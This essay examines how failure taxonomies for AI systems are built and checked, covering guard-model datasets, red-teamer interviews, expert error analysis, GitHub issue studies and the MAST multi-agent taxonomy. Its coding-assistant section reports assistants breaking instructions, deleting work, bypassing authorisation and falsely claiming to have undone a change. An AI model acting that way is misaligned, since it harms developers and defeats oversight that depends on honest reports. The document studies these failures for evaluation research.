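Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025), in *AEGIS2.0*, took up the problem of the uninformative "Other". They work at the chip company NVIDIA and built their dataset to train guard models, which classify prompts and replies as safe or unsafe so that a system can block the unsafe ones. They started from 12 core categories that overlapped with existing lists from OpenAI, Google, Meta and others. An annotator who found none of them suitable chose "Other" and then either picked from a set of hazards outside the core list or described the hazard in free text, with an explanation. The team later standardised the free text into nine more categories:

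- Illegal activity
- Immoral/unethical
- Unauthorized advice
- Political/misinformation/conspiracy
- Fraud/deception
- Copyright/trademark/plagiarism
- High-risk government decision making
- Malware
- Manipulation

A further label, "Needs Caution", was for conversations without enough context to judge. This separates uncertain cases from new kinds of hazard, which a plain "Other" can mix. "Needs Caution" was the majority label for 3,840 (13%) of the 29,048 items that people annotated. If those had gone into "Other", anyone searching it for new hazards would have had to read past them.

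The annotators wrote free text, but their instructions linked to examples of possible "Other" categories. Bollen and Halpin's experiment with website tags found that suggestions of this kind change the words people choose, so some of the nine categories may have begun as examples in the guidelines. Checking this would require comparing the examples with the raw entries.

Grouping the free-text entries into categories is the most important step for anyone who wants to copy the method, but Ghosh and colleagues describe it in about a sentence. They don't report how many entries there were, who grouped them, or whether a second person would have arrived at the same nine groups. They call the new categories sparse, and mention in an appendix that they later merged some categories from an expanded list.

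The merging seems to have been uneven. "Malware" is narrow enough that two people would probably apply it the same way, but "Immoral/unethical" could cover nearly everything on the core list. "Illegal activity" overlaps with the core category "Criminal planning/confessions", and a scam fits both "Fraud/deception" and "Manipulation". The paper calls the nine categories "fine-grained", but several are broader than the core categories they supplement. Perhaps the annotators wrote "unethical" many times. If so, standardising the entries preserved their vagueness, and somebody should have asked the annotators what they meant.

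### What 74% agreement can mean

Twelve annotators labeled the items, with at least three annotations for each. They used a tool that hid their colleagues' labels, whereas Anthropic's reviewers could discuss examples in a shared chat channel. Project leads checked at least 15% of the items and sent corrections back. The annotators also revised their own earlier labels between batches, and the whole group had regular training on common disagreements.

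Annotators agreed about 74% of the time. This figure is hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify which choice it refers to or correct it for chance. We can estimate kappa from how often each majority label occurred. Kappa would be about 0.56 if the figure refers to the choice between safe, unsafe and "Needs Caution", and about 0.48 if it refers to the choice between unsafe and everything else. Either value would be close to the 0.55 that Anthropic's reviewers achieved on attack success, even though 74% looks much better. If the figure refers to the full list of categories, kappa would be considerably higher, because chance agreement is lower when there are more options.

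A guard model the team trained on the data predicted hazard categories with up to 94% accuracy, but this doesn't show that the borders between categories are clear either. Because safety categories often overlap, the researchers grouped them into broad themes and counted any prediction within the right theme as correct. On OpenAI's test data, for instance, they accepted "Profanity" for items that OpenAI had labelled sexual, hateful or harassing.

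### Whether the nine categories helped

Ghosh and colleagues tested the new categories with an ablation, an experiment that removes one component to measure its effect. They trained guard models on the same items with the same safe and unsafe labels. One version listed only the core categories in its prompt and put everything else under "Other", and another also listed the nine new ones. They scored both on outside test sets with F1, a measure with a maximum of 1 that combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the model flags.

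| Training data | Core categories only | Core categories plus the nine |
|---|---|---|
| Main dataset | 0.787 | 0.803 |
| Main dataset plus refusals | 0.813 | 0.808 |

On the main dataset, the longer list scored 0.016 higher. Nearly all of this gain came from one of the four tests, where the score rose from 0.789 to 0.847. Scores rose slightly on two of the other tests and fell on the third. After the team added 5,200 examples of an assistant refusing a harmful request, the shorter list scored marginally higher.

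The ablation doesn't establish that free-text input is beneficial, though the paper presents it as evidence for this. The advantage disappears after a change to the training data unrelated to the categories. The ablation also compares having the nine categories with not having them, so it doesn't show that basing them on annotators' free text helped. Nine categories that an engineer came up with quickly might have done equally well. Finally, F1 measures only whether a model separates safe from unsafe. A company that wants to know how often its assistant gives unauthorised advice needs that category even if it doesn't improve F1.

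The stronger argument for the text field is that without it, an annotator who noticed malware or plagiarism could have recorded only "Other", and the team would have had to reread those conversations to learn what was in them.

### Asking the red-teamers what they mean

Interviewers can ask people what they meant by a label, which Anthropic and NVIDIA could not easily have done thousands of times. In December 2022 and January 2023, Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people who attacked language models, and they used grounded theory to build a taxonomy from the interviews (*Summon a demon and bind it*, 2025). Two researchers coded the first three interviews together, then invited one of the three interviewees to join them as a coder because they wanted his knowledge of the subject's social side in the analysis. The three coders split ten interviews among themselves, coded two more jointly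 and wrote descriptions for many of the tags. Inie coded the remaining 13 alone.

This open coding produced 265 tags on more than 2,000 highlighted passages. Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) list all the tags in the study's preprint, and such untidied labels are rarely available. The tags include "harms", "specific harm" and "harm" in quotation marks, and the same activity could be tagged as a "method", a "strategy" or a "tactic". Axial coding sorted the tags into 16 categories and an uncategorised group of 46.

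One of the 46 is "LinkedIn Brain". On its own the phrase is as opaque as "Another Lisbon", but in an interview a participant used it to describe output so bland that it seems unnatural. This is a recognisable failure mode that doesn't fit into a list of hazards like NVIDIA's. If the researchers hadn't published their list and quoted the participant, it could have stayed in an uncategorised group for good.

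The participants didn't agree on what to call the activity. Six called it "prompt engineering", the most popular name, and four called it "red teaming". Others gave at least 23 different terms, including "alchemy" and "fairness evaluation", and one participant answered with a picture. Inie and colleagues chose "red teaming", although it came second, because it fitted what people had described themselves doing. "Engineering", for example, suggested more planning than most participants recognised in their own work.

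The taxonomy groups 35 techniques into 12 strategies, and the strategies into five broad categories. Participants supplied most of the technique names, and the researchers coined the names of the strategies and categories. Developers kept fixing weaknesses during the study, and the researchers observed that techniques go out of date sooner than strategies. A failure taxonomy could likewise let its lowest level change with each version of a system and keep the higher levels fixed, so that their totals remain comparable across versions.

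Inie and colleagues deliberately avoid giving exact numbers of participants for most findings, reasoning that a way of attacking a model exists even if only one person uses it. They stopped interviewing at saturation, but within a small and closely connected group. They had started with the most active people in online discussions and asked each for further contacts, and one participant estimated that the active community on Twitter was a dozen people at most. An attacker who worked alone and never posted would have been hard to reach this way.

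### Targets chosen in advance

At the opposite extreme, a team can fix the categories before anyone attacks the model, as the industry consortium MLCommons did for AILuminate, a benchmark with twelve hazard categories such as violent crimes, hate and privacy. A committee's list makes sense there because a benchmark that compares models from different companies has to test them all on the same categories. However, the benchmark doesn't count failures outside the list.

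STAR applied the idea to human red-teamers. A program generated instructions that specified which content-policy rule each person should attack, how aggressively, and in what kind of use, such as searching for information. For hate speech and stereotypes, the instructions also specified a demographic group. The red-teamer still chose the topic. The study collected 8,360 dialogues this way in January 2024.

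Category frequencies from such a study mostly reflect the instructions. "Gender/race bias, women" makes up 25% of STAR's sample in the table above because the researchers assigned red-teamers to that target. Assigning targets gave them enough attacks on each one to compare failure rates. They found that the model's tendency to produce hate or stereotypes about a combination of race and gender couldn't be predicted from its tendencies for race and gender separately. A dataset of freely chosen attacks might contain too few attacks on some combinations to detect this.

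Weidinger and colleagues also argue that open-ended instructions don't lead to broader coverage, but their cluster counts only partly support this. The three largest of the twenty clusters hold 56% of STAR's dialogues and a similar share of Anthropic's (52%), but 43% of those from DEF CON, where the instructions were also more open. A safer conclusion may be that free choice doesn't guarantee variety, since Anthropic's workers could have attacked anything and more than half of the sampled conversations still fell into three clusters.

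STAR collected free text at a later stage. Two annotators rated on a four-point scale whether the model had broken the rule, and each explained why. If their ratings differed by two or more points, a third person read both explanations and gave another rating. Agreement was moderate, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.50 (another chance-corrected measure on which 1 is perfect). How safe a model looked also depended on who was hired to rate it. Annotators from the group under attack judged that the model had broken the hate-speech rule in 50% of dialogues, compared with 41% for annotators from outside it.

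The written reasons explained some of the disagreement. Annotators differed on whether a fictional story with harmful stereotypes breaks the rule, and on whether the model is at fault when it behaves well until the user tricks it. Ratings alone would have shown only that two people disagreed. With the reasons, a team can write the missing boundary rule, for example that stereotypes in fiction count unless the story challenges them, and have the annotators rate those dialogues again.

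## Notes by one expert and reports by many users

Hamel Husain and Shreya Shankar, who teach a course on evaluating products built on language models, would have one person write the rule when annotators disagree about a case such as harmful stereotypes in fiction. They call this person a "benevolent dictator". *How many people should annotate my LLM outputs?* (2025), a page on Husain's website, hamel.dev, recommends this for most small and medium-sized companies. The dictator should be an expert in the product's subject, such as a psychologist for a mental health chatbot or a customer service director for a support assistant, and makes the final decision with input from colleagues if needed.

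Other researchers have gone the opposite way and built taxonomies from reports by hundreds of users who never agreed on any terms.

### Error analysis by one person

Husain and Shankar call their method error analysis. Husain and Shankar (2025), in *Why is “error analysis” so important in AI evals*, describe four steps:

1. The team collects transcripts that represent how people use the product. If it has no users yet, it can generate artificial requests.
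2. The expert reads the transcripts and writes an open note on what went wrong in each. This is open coding.
3. The expert groups similar notes into categories, which is axial coding, and counts the failures in each. A language model can help with the grouping.
4. The expert reads more transcripts and refines the categories until new ones stop revealing failure modes or changing the existing ones.

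*Error analysis to find failure modes* (Strick van Linschoten, 2025) summarises a session of the course and adds practical details. To generate artificial requests, a team picks at least three dimensions of use, such as the feature, the type of user and the difficulty of the request. It writes about 50 combinations, drops those that make no sense and turns the rest into 100 requests. For the travel assistant, one combination might be a cancellation, a first-time customer and a vaguely worded question.

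The course also recommends categories that a reader can mark yes or no, because the points on a five-point scale are harder to define. Reading and note-taking should take about 80% of the time, or roughly an hour for 100 transcripts. That leaves 36 seconds per transcript, which may be enough for a short chat but not for a long agent run with dozens of tool calls.

### Why the expert notes only the first failure

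Husain and Shankar advise beginners to note the first failure in each transcript, because an early error can cause later ones. In the refund conversation, the assistant first failed to retry the lookup and then invented terms. An expert following the rule would write "no retry after timeout" and move on. In the course, they also advise against looking for root causes at this stage, so the expert wouldn't investigate why the lookup was slow.

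The rule saves time and draws attention to the point where a repair might prevent several failures at once. But it changes what the counts mean. Suppose an expert reads 100 transcripts from each of two versions of the assistant, and the new version retries after timeouts:

| Number of transcripts with each failure | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| No retry after timeout | 20 | 0 |
| *Unsupported terms*, anywhere in the transcript | 25 | 15 |
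| *Unsupported terms*, as the first failure | 10 | 15 |

In the old version, 15 of the 25 transcripts with invented terms also had an earlier timeout, so the first-failure rule did not count those inventions. The new version invents terms less often, but the first-failure count rises from 10 to 15 because no other failure comes before the invention. Husain and Shankar allow the expert to note every independent failure where feasible. A team that wants to compare versions should record every failure when it relabels the sample, including those caused by an earlier error.

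### How many transcripts to read

Strick van Linschoten reports that Husain called 100 transcripts a "magic number" to get people started, with no particular reason behind it. Husain and Shankar's current instructions, revised in September 2026, use a varied pool of about 100 transcripts, and the expert no longer has to read all of it in order. An AI agent first clusters the transcripts and picks a diverse sample. The expert annotates at least 30 without seeing the agent's suggestions. The agent then searches the rest for likely examples of the failures the expert described, and the expert accepts or rejects each one.

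The stopping rule is saturation. For routine checks, hamel.dev's *What's a minimum viable evaluation setup?* (2025) suggests spending 30 minutes on 20 to 50 outputs after every significant change.

Having an agent search for described failures saves a lot of reading, but it finds more of what the expert has already noticed. New categories may stop appearing because the agent isn't searching for them. A failure that occurs in one conversation in a hundred can easily be missing from a pool of 100. Once the agent has selected transcripts for their likely failures, the share with a given failure no longer estimates how often customers encounter it. A team that needs that rate should set aside a random sample and have the expert read all of it.

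### What one author settles, and what stays hidden

Synonyms are much less of a problem when one person writes all the labels. Someone who writes "made up the refund policy" on Monday will probably recognise "invented cancellation terms" on Thursday as the same failure. Even a cryptic label like "Another Lisbon" is harmless if its author also does the grouping. One person's vocabulary still changes over time, so relabelling remains necessary.

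A single expert can also settle boundary disputes quickly. If the expert decides that a misread policy is not an *Unsupported terms* failure, that becomes the rule, and the team can return to fixing the assistant. For a small company, this speed may well be more useful than a kappa value.

One expert's notes don't show where other readers would have disagreed. In the STAR study, for example, annotators from the group under attack found violations of the hate-speech rule more often than other annotators did. A single expert would have produced one figure, with no sign of this difference.

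Blind spots are harder to detect because they don't show up in the notes. An expert in hotel contracts will catch wrong refund terms but might not notice that the assistant read out another guest's booking number. Saturation doesn't reveal blind spots, since someone who never notices privacy failures will stop finding new categories without having recorded a privacy failure. A quick check is to have a colleague from a different background write notes on 20 or 30 of the same transcripts before seeing the expert's. The expert can keep the final say over the categories and use the colleague's notes only to look for missing ones.

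### Criteria that change during grading

A single expert may still disagree with their own earlier judgements. Shreya Shankar and others observed this in a test of EvalGen, a tool that helps people build automatic checks for a language model's outputs. GPT-4 suggests criteria based on the task's instructions, and the user edits them. The user then marks outputs as good or bad, and the tool selects the checks that best match those marks.

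In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) gave the tool to nine practitioners who used language models in real products. The supplied task was to extract up to three well-known people, companies or other entities from each of 100 tweets, excluding hashtags. Participants had up to 40 minutes and thought aloud. Six started from GPT-4's suggested criteria, one wrote a criterion before asking for suggestions, and two graded some outputs first.

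Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants had a criterion that extracted entities should be proper nouns, and at first they rejected any output with an entity that wasn't one. After seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to require only that most of the entities be proper nouns. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift: people need criteria to grade outputs, but grading helps them work out what their criteria are.

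All five were among the eight participants who had been pleased that the suggested criteria reflected what they wanted. So a person's approval of a list is weak evidence that the list will still seem right once they see the outputs.

The hashtag criterion had an unnoticed ambiguity, which in a codebook would be a case of polysemy. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant didn't want Nike extracted at all, while another wanted "Nike" without the symbol. Both received the same automatic check, which looked for "#" and so matched only the second participant's grades.

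The study was small, and the participants were mostly grading outputs for someone else's task. An expert who has worked on a product for years may start with firmer criteria. Shankar and colleagues doubt that more time would have stopped the criteria from drifting, because participants were adapting them to the particular outputs they saw. A 40-minute session can't settle whether they are right, but it does show that competent people can write a reasonable definition and soon meet cases that make them change it. A definition written before anyone has read the transcripts should therefore count as a draft.

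If the early grades stay as they are, the final count mixes two definitions. Suppose 30% of outputs contain at least one entity that isn't a proper noun, but most of the entities are wrong in only 10%. A grader applies the strict rule to the first 40 outputs and the lenient one to the remaining 60. The expected number of failures is 0.30 × 40 + 0.10 × 60 = 18. The strict rule alone would have given 30 and the lenient rule 10, so 18% isn't the failure rate under either rule.

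Relabelling the first 40 makes the counts consistent, but someone still has to judge whether the change was a good one. According to Strick van Linschoten, the course encourages people to welcome drift as a sign that they understand their data better. It often is, but a grader can also relax a rule because the model keeps breaking it, and then a common failure disappears from the taxonomy. Writing down the reason for each change makes this easier to catch. Before comparing two versions of a system, the team should relabel transcripts from both with the final definitions.

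Trying to be consistent can hide the problem. One participant twice marked an output as bad to match earlier grades, despite not believing it was bad.

### 705 reports from people running models themselves

An expert sees only the uses in the sample, whereas users run into failures on equipment and tasks the expert may never have considered. Many developers of open-source models collect reports on GitHub, a code-hosting site where anyone can publicly describe a problem by filing an "issue". *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) builds a taxonomy from issues about the DeepSeek, Llama and Qwen model families. These users were running or fine-tuning (further training) the models on their own infrastructure.

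The researchers began with 5,302 issues. A search for words such as "error", "crash", "slow" and "unexpected" left 2,176, and two rounds of manual review reduced these to 705 confirmed failures. The search probably found some kinds of failure more reliably than others, so differences in wording can distort the counts before anyone has created a category. A crash usually prints a message containing "error", which users paste into their reports. The study would miss a report that says only "the model keeps repeating the same sentence", because it contains none of the 14 search terms.

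Two annotators wrote initial codes for a random 20% of the issues. The team grouped these codes into a hierarchy and checked it on new issues until saturation. The hierarchy separated symptoms from causes, with 33 detailed categories for symptoms and 27 for causes. Six researchers then wrote a guide with definitions and boundary examples for all 60 categories. They tried it on 50 issues and discussed their differences until they agreed on how to apply it. Two annotators then independently labelled each of the 705 issues, and a senior author settled the remaining conflicts.

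The main counts show why separate facets are useful:

| Cause | Crash | Incorrect output or behaviour | Hang or slow performance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environment and infrastructure | 227 | 69 | 24 | 320 |
| User configuration and usage | 104 | 70 | 7 | 181 |
| Data and input | 46 | 37 | 0 | 83 |
| Software defect | 35 | 63 | 3 | 101 |
| Unknown | 19 | 0 | 1 | 20 |
| Total | 431 | 239 | 35 | 705 |

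Crashes make up 61% of the reports, and more than half of those crashes come from the user's environment, often an incompatible version of a software library. Incorrect output has no single dominant cause. Nonsensical text, for example, may come from a wrong setting, an incompatible library or a bug in the tokenizer, which splits text into units for the model.

(The paper's text gives 179 for user configuration, but its table gives 181, which is the number needed for the total to reach 705.)

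Yu and colleagues report that Cohen's kappa exceeded 0.92 for symptom, cause and stage of use, though another passage in the paper gives 0.90. Both figures are far above the 0.32 to 0.55 that Anthropic's reviewers reached on whether an attack had succeeded. The pilot and the guide probably helped, but the material was also easier to label. People seldom disagree about whether a program crashed, and the discussion below an issue often includes error logs or a diagnosis from the developers. The high overall figure doesn't show that all 60 categories are reliable. "Slow loading speed", for example, contains only one issue, too few to measure agreement on that category.

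### 547 incidents with coding assistants

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) is a study of coding assistants that edit files and run commands. The researchers first screened 68,816 papers, kept 185 that described failures of AI-written code, and used the failure modes in them as an initial codebook. To find incidents, they collected 16,586 GitHub issues. Three language models narrowed these to 789 candidates by majority vote, and human reviewers confirmed 547 safety failures.

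The first author coded 118 issues to fit the codebook to real incidents. Two more annotators trained on 100 issues with the draft taxonomy, then coded test sets of 30 and 39 issues on their own. The three annotators then coded the remaining issues independently, and when two of them disagreed, the third led a discussion until everyone agreed. They kept adding codes for new kinds of failure. The final taxonomy has 33 types of risk in seven groups.

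An issue could have several labels. In one case, a developer told the assistant to add code without modifying existing code. The assistant changed a configuration file anyway, and the system failed to start. The assistant then falsely claimed to have undone the change. Annotators who recorded only the first failure would probably leave out this false claim, although an engineer would want to know about it even if the first error had been harmless.

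The most common labels were:

| Type of risk | Incidents | Share of 547 | Papers in the literature set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint and instruction violation | 221 | 40.4% | 2 |
| Destructive operations | 134 | 24.5% | 0 |
| Authorization bypass | 100 | 18.3% | 0 |
| Contextual forgetting | 89 | 16.3% | 1 |
| Deception | 86 | 15.7% | 0 |

Because an incident can have several labels, these numbers can't be added to count incidents. The top three have 455 labels between them, but they could cover from 221 incidents (40%) to 455 (83%), depending on how much they overlap.

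The last column shows that a list taken only from the literature would have fitted the incidents badly. Ten papers discussed copyright violations, which occurred in one incident, while no paper in the set covered destructive operations. With a closed list, annotators would have had to put 134 incidents of deleted or overwritten work under "Other" or in a category that didn't fit. Starting from the literature did little harm here because the annotators could add to the list.

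Some of Al Hasan and Biswas's boundary rules are good models for a codebook. "Deception" requires a claim of having done something without evidence of doing it, and "fabrication" also requires forged evidence, such as a fake test log. They specify that both words describe observable output, not the model's intent. But they also use "deception" in a separate facet for what the assistant actually did, where bug-fixing and explanation tasks alone have 133 instances. The study's count of deception can therefore be 86 or 133, depending on the facet.

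Kappa was 0.93 on the first test set and 1.00 on the second. Both values measure the annotators' agreement with the first author, who wrote the codebook and the taxonomy they trained on. They show that other people could learn one author's way of reading the incidents, but two teams starting separately might have created different categories. The test sets were also small for 33 types of risk. A type with 10 incidents among the 547 would appear about 1.3 times on average in the 69 test issues, so these values are weak evidence of agreement on the rarer types.

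### What reports can't show

Al Hasan and Biswas found that over 65% of incidents arose when people asked for bug fixes or for help with setup and configuration. They acknowledge that this doesn't give a failure rate per task, but still conclude that letting an assistant change a codebase significantly increases the likelihood of a safety failure. That is plausible, since an assistant needs write access to delete files, but the counts don't establish it, because no one knows how many tasks of each kind went well. Bug fixing and setup would be about as risky as other tasks if they made up 65% of all use, but would fail more than four times as often as other tasks if they made up 30%.

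Changes over time have the same problem. Yu and colleagues treat a 68% drop in reported issues from Llama 2 to Llama 3 as a sign that the software had matured. It may have, but the drop could also reflect fewer users, less time to file reports or a move to other forums. They also note that incorrect output rose from 14.0% of reports to 29.4%. Since the total had fallen to 32% of its earlier level, the number of such reports fell by about a third (0.294 × 0.32 = 0.094, compared with 0.140), and their share rose because reports of crashes fell faster.

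One report can also represent many affected users. Both studies removed known duplicates, which is sensible when building categories but means a bug affecting thousands of people can count the same as one affecting three.

Users also have to notice a failure before they can report it. In one incident, an assistant set up an oversized cloud database, and the developer discovered this six months later from a bill of $2,400 for something that should have cost about $30. If the overcharge had been $5 a month, the developer might never have reported it. People are probably also more willing to report losing a day's work than a small annoyance. Al Hasan and Biswas rated 326 of the 547 incidents as high or critical in severity, but these were all reported safety failures, and the share among all failures could be much lower.

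An expert who reads a random sample has a denominator, the number of transcripts read. So it makes sense to use reports to discover categories and a random sample to count how often each one occurs.

### From reports to tests

Reports can also suggest what to test. Cabrera, Druck and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering and Validating AI Errors With Crowdsourced Failure Reports*, used them this way to study a model that detects whether a person in a photo is wearing glasses. The model was over 99% accurate, and the researchers wanted to know what its remaining errors had in common. They showed crowdworkers images the model had misclassified, asked why it might have failed, and collected 163 reports. They collected another 55 about an image-captioning model, but asked how the captions were wrong, because the nature of the errors was less obvious.

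The researchers had also tried short tags, but found they needed full sentences to capture actions and complex features of an image. For example, "thin frames that blend into the face" suggests something to check, which a tag such as "glasses" would not have done here.

Deblinder extracted key phrases from the reports and placed related ones near each other on a map, so that "frames" appeared close to "lenses" even when no report used both. Ten people with machine-learning experience used the map to form hypotheses about the model's weaknesses. Seven proposed thin, clear or missing rims, five proposed dark or tinted lenses, and four proposed covered eyes. Three of the eight hypotheses in the combined list each came from only one person. The researchers had asked each person for only two or three hypotheses, so leaving one out doesn't show that a person had overlooked it. Still, any one of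 these people working alone for an hour would have left out most of the list.

Three participants weren't sure how specific to be, for example whether to write "face is obstructed" or "hair is covering their face". One started with the general hypothesis and narrowed it if the tests didn't support it. Testing like this is a better way to decide how broad a category should be than arguing about its name.

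Cabrera and colleagues give two reasons for testing a hypothesis before believing it. First, the reports cover only errors, so the model might handle most people with clear frames correctly. Second, the worker's explanation may be wrong. Perhaps those people also wore their glasses low on the face, and the position caused the error. Deblinder therefore let participants find new images that matched a hypothesis and see how often the model was right on them. Participants could also edit an image, for instance by darkening the frames, and check whether the answer changed.

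To test whether the categories could help fix the model, the researchers retrained it with 673 extra images that represented the most common hypotheses. A comparison model received 644 extra images of people with and without glasses, which didn't target those weaknesses. The targeted images gave better results at almost every training set size, although the benefit shrank as the sets grew. Because the researchers added images for several weaknesses together, the experiment is stronger evidence for the set of categories as a whole than for any single category.

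A team could test the refund failure in a similar way. Suppose it runs 50 conversations in which the policy lookup times out and 50 in which it works, and the assistant invents terms in 31 of the first group (62%) and 2 of the second (4%). The timeout clearly matters. To estimate how often customers are affected, the team also needs the frequency of timeouts, which it can get from its server logs. If 3% of real conversations include a timeout, the assistant invents terms in about 0.62 × 3% + 0.04 × 97% = 5.7% of all conversations. About two-thirds of those failures happen when the lookup works, so fixing the timeouts would leave most of them.

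## MAST: six experts code agent transcripts by hand

The travel assistant works alone, and its transcript might fill a page or two. Multi-agent systems produce much longer transcripts because several language-model agents with different roles pass messages to one another. In ChatDev, for example, agents play the chief executive, technology officer, engineer and reviewer of a software company, and together they write the program a user asked for. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) ask why such systems often do little better than a single agent. They built the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) from transcripts that average more than 15,000 lines each. Reading 100 of these in an hour, the pace of the error-analysis course, would mean reading over 400 lines a second.

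### From transcripts to 14 failure modes

Six expert annotators analysed more than 150 transcripts, totalling over two million lines, from five systems that the researchers chose for variety. The systems included a group of agents that solve maths problems, one that carries out errands across simulated phone apps, and ChatDev. The annotators followed grounded theory, from open coding through to saturation.

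To test the draft taxonomy, three annotators separately marked which failure modes occurred in each of the same five transcripts. Their average Cohen's kappa was 0.24, which is poor for people who had worked on the same project. They then discussed the transcripts until they agreed about every mode in all five, changing some definitions and splitting, merging, adding and deleting modes as they went.

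Cemri and colleagues were careful not to measure the revised taxonomy on the transcripts they had used to revise it. The three annotators labelled five new ones and reached 0.92. They then labelled another five without changing the taxonomy and reached 0.84. The final version has 14 modes:

| Group | Failure mode | What happens | Share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design issues | Disobey task specification | An agent breaks a requirement of the task | 11.8% |
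| | Disobey role specification | An agent acts outside its assigned role | 1.5% |
| | Step repetition | Agents redo steps they have already completed | 15.7% |
| | Loss of conversation history | An agent loses recent context and goes back to an earlier state | 2.8% |
| | Unaware of termination conditions | Agents don't recognise when they should stop | 12.4% |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Conversation reset | The dialogue restarts for no good reason | 2.2% |
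| | Fail to ask for clarification | An agent goes ahead with unclear or incomplete information | 6.8% |
| | Task derailment | Agents drift away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Information withholding | An agent doesn't pass on something another agent needs | 0.85% |
| | Ignored other agent's input | An agent disregards what another agent told it | 1.9% |
| | Reasoning-action mismatch | An agent reasons one way and acts another | 13.2% |
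| Task verification | Premature termination | Agents stop before the task is complete | 6.2% |
| | No or incomplete verification | Agents skip all or part of the checking | 8.2% |
| | Incorrect verification | Agents check the result but do it badly | 9.1% |

The shares come from a later, larger set of transcripts that a language model labelled. They are shares of all labels, so they add up to 100% even though one transcript can have several labels.

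MAST has no category for invented facts and no residual category, so a coder who applied it to the refund conversation would have no obvious place to put the made-up cancellation terms. This limit is reasonable for a taxonomy about coordination between agents, but a team that adopts MAST for a customer-service product would need to add to it.

### Boundaries between similar modes

One of the paper's examples shows how an observation becomes a category. A supervisor agent asks a phone agent to log in to an account. The phone agent learns that the username must be a phone number but doesn't tell the supervisor, which keeps supplying an email address. After several failed attempts, the supervisor gives up.

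An open code for this might read "phone agent knows the username format, doesn't tell supervisor". Removing the phones and usernames gives *Information withholding*. The supervisor also never asked which login details were needed, so the same transcript shows *Fail to ask for clarification*.

A small change to the transcript would change the label. If the phone agent had explained the format and the supervisor had sent the email address anyway, the failure would be *Ignored other agent's input*. If the explanation had dropped out of the supervisor's context, it would be *Loss of conversation history*, which belongs to a different group. Cemri and colleagues give as a reason for such narrow modes that all these failures look like missing information on the surface. To tell them apart, a coder has to find where the information first appears and follow it through the messages, possibly for thousands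 of lines.

The border between the last two modes in the table, incomplete and incorrect verification, is less clear. When a system had to write a chess game, its verifier checked only whether the code compiled, not whether the game followed the rules. This could count as incomplete verification, but it also fits the paper's definition of incorrect verification, which includes a failure to "adequately validate" important information, since a compile check is hardly adequate for a chess game. A rule could separate the two by labeling a failure *incomplete* if no agent ran the necessary check and *incorrect* if an agent ran it and drew the wrong conclusion. The choice affects the ranking, because the two modes together hold 17.3% of labels, more than *Step repetition*, the largest single mode.

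Stopping too late and stopping too early are easier to tell apart, but users of the taxonomy may want to group them. In a later post with IBM researchers, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) combine *Premature termination* and *Unaware of termination conditions* as "termination confusion" and recommend fixing both by letting ordinary code decide when the agents are finished. MAST puts the two modes in different groups, so anyone who looks only at group totals would miss the connection.

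The group names can also mislead. "Inter-agent misalignment" accounts for 32.3% of labels, but its largest mode, *Reasoning-action mismatch*, needs only one agent. The two modes that most plainly require a second agent, withholding information and ignoring it, together make up 2.75% of labels. A manager who saw only the group's total might overestimate how much a better messaging protocol would help. For teams that want detail on messages, *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, describes AgentAsk, a scheme that classifies only errors in hand-offs between agents, such as missing data or a reference whose meaning has drifted.

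### What the kappa of 0.88 rests on

Cemri and colleagues report agreement of 0.88 for MAST, the average of the second and third rounds, which together covered ten transcripts. Agreement was 0.24 in the first round, which covered five other transcripts, and they used that round to rewrite the definitions.

Each annotator answers yes or no for 14 modes on each of ten transcripts, which makes 140 decisions. Most answers are no. Suppose two annotators each mark 22 of the 140 boxes, about two modes per transcript, and 20 of those marks coincide. They disagree on four boxes, and kappa is 0.89. If only 19 marks coincide, they disagree on six boxes, and kappa falls to 0.84. Two more disagreements lower kappa by 0.05, which is more than half the drop from 0.92 to 0.84, so that drop probably means little.

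The rare modes are a bigger problem, as in the coding-assistant study. If the shares in the table hold for these transcripts, 22 marks would include, on average, fewer than one each for *Disobey role specification*, *Loss of conversation history*, *Conversation reset*, *Information withholding* and *Ignored other agent's input*. So although the overall kappa of 0.88 is good evidence of agreement on step repetition, it provides almost none for rare modes such as information withholding.

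The three annotators had rewritten the definitions together after arguing over the same five transcripts. Their agreement probably rose from 0.24 to 0.92 partly because the new definitions were clearer and partly because the annotators had learned how the others read a transcript and settled on conventions they never wrote down. For instance, they might all have come to treat a second attempt after an error message as a sensible retry, not as step repetition. Someone who had only the written definition, which covers needless repetition of completed steps, would have to guess whether to count that attempt.

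Discussion also favours whoever argues best. If one annotator is persuasive but wrong, the other two may adopt the mistake, and kappa will rise. Keeping the marks from before the discussion guards against this to some extent, because later readers can see which modes the annotators disagreed on and how they changed their marks. MAST's first-round figure is useful for the same reason. Many papers would have published only the 0.88, which would have hidden how little the experts agreed at first, even with a draft taxonomy in front of them.

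### What outside annotators would add

Cemri and colleagues also tested the finished taxonomy on transcripts from systems and tasks that weren't used to build it, and human annotators reached a kappa of 0.79. This is encouraging because a taxonomy can easily fit only the systems it came from. However, the check tested the definitions on new material, not with new readers, so it doesn't show how well they would work for new readers.

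The paper reports no test with outside annotators. In a fairly simple test, two people who know multi-agent systems but had no contact with the project would use the written definitions and examples to label transcripts, without consulting each other or the team. They would then compare their labels with each other's and with the team's. High agreement between the outsiders but low agreement with the team would suggest that the text has a clear meaning, but not the one the team intended.

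A second pair of outsiders could use the draft definitions from before the first discussion. If their agreement was about 0.3 and the first pair's was about 0.8, rewriting the definitions caused the improvement. If both pairs were at about 0.3, the improvement came mostly from an understanding that the original annotators shared but hadn't written down.

The choice of transcripts also matters because some failure modes are rare. At about two labels per transcript, *Information withholding* would appear in about one transcript in fifty, so a random sample would need more than 500 transcripts to contain ten cases. At 15,000 lines each, that is too many to read for this purpose. It would be more practical to mix transcripts that an earlier labeller had flagged for each rare mode with unflagged ones, and report agreement for each mode separately. The resulting kappas would describe that mixture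 and not the population, which is fine if the purpose is to find weak definitions.

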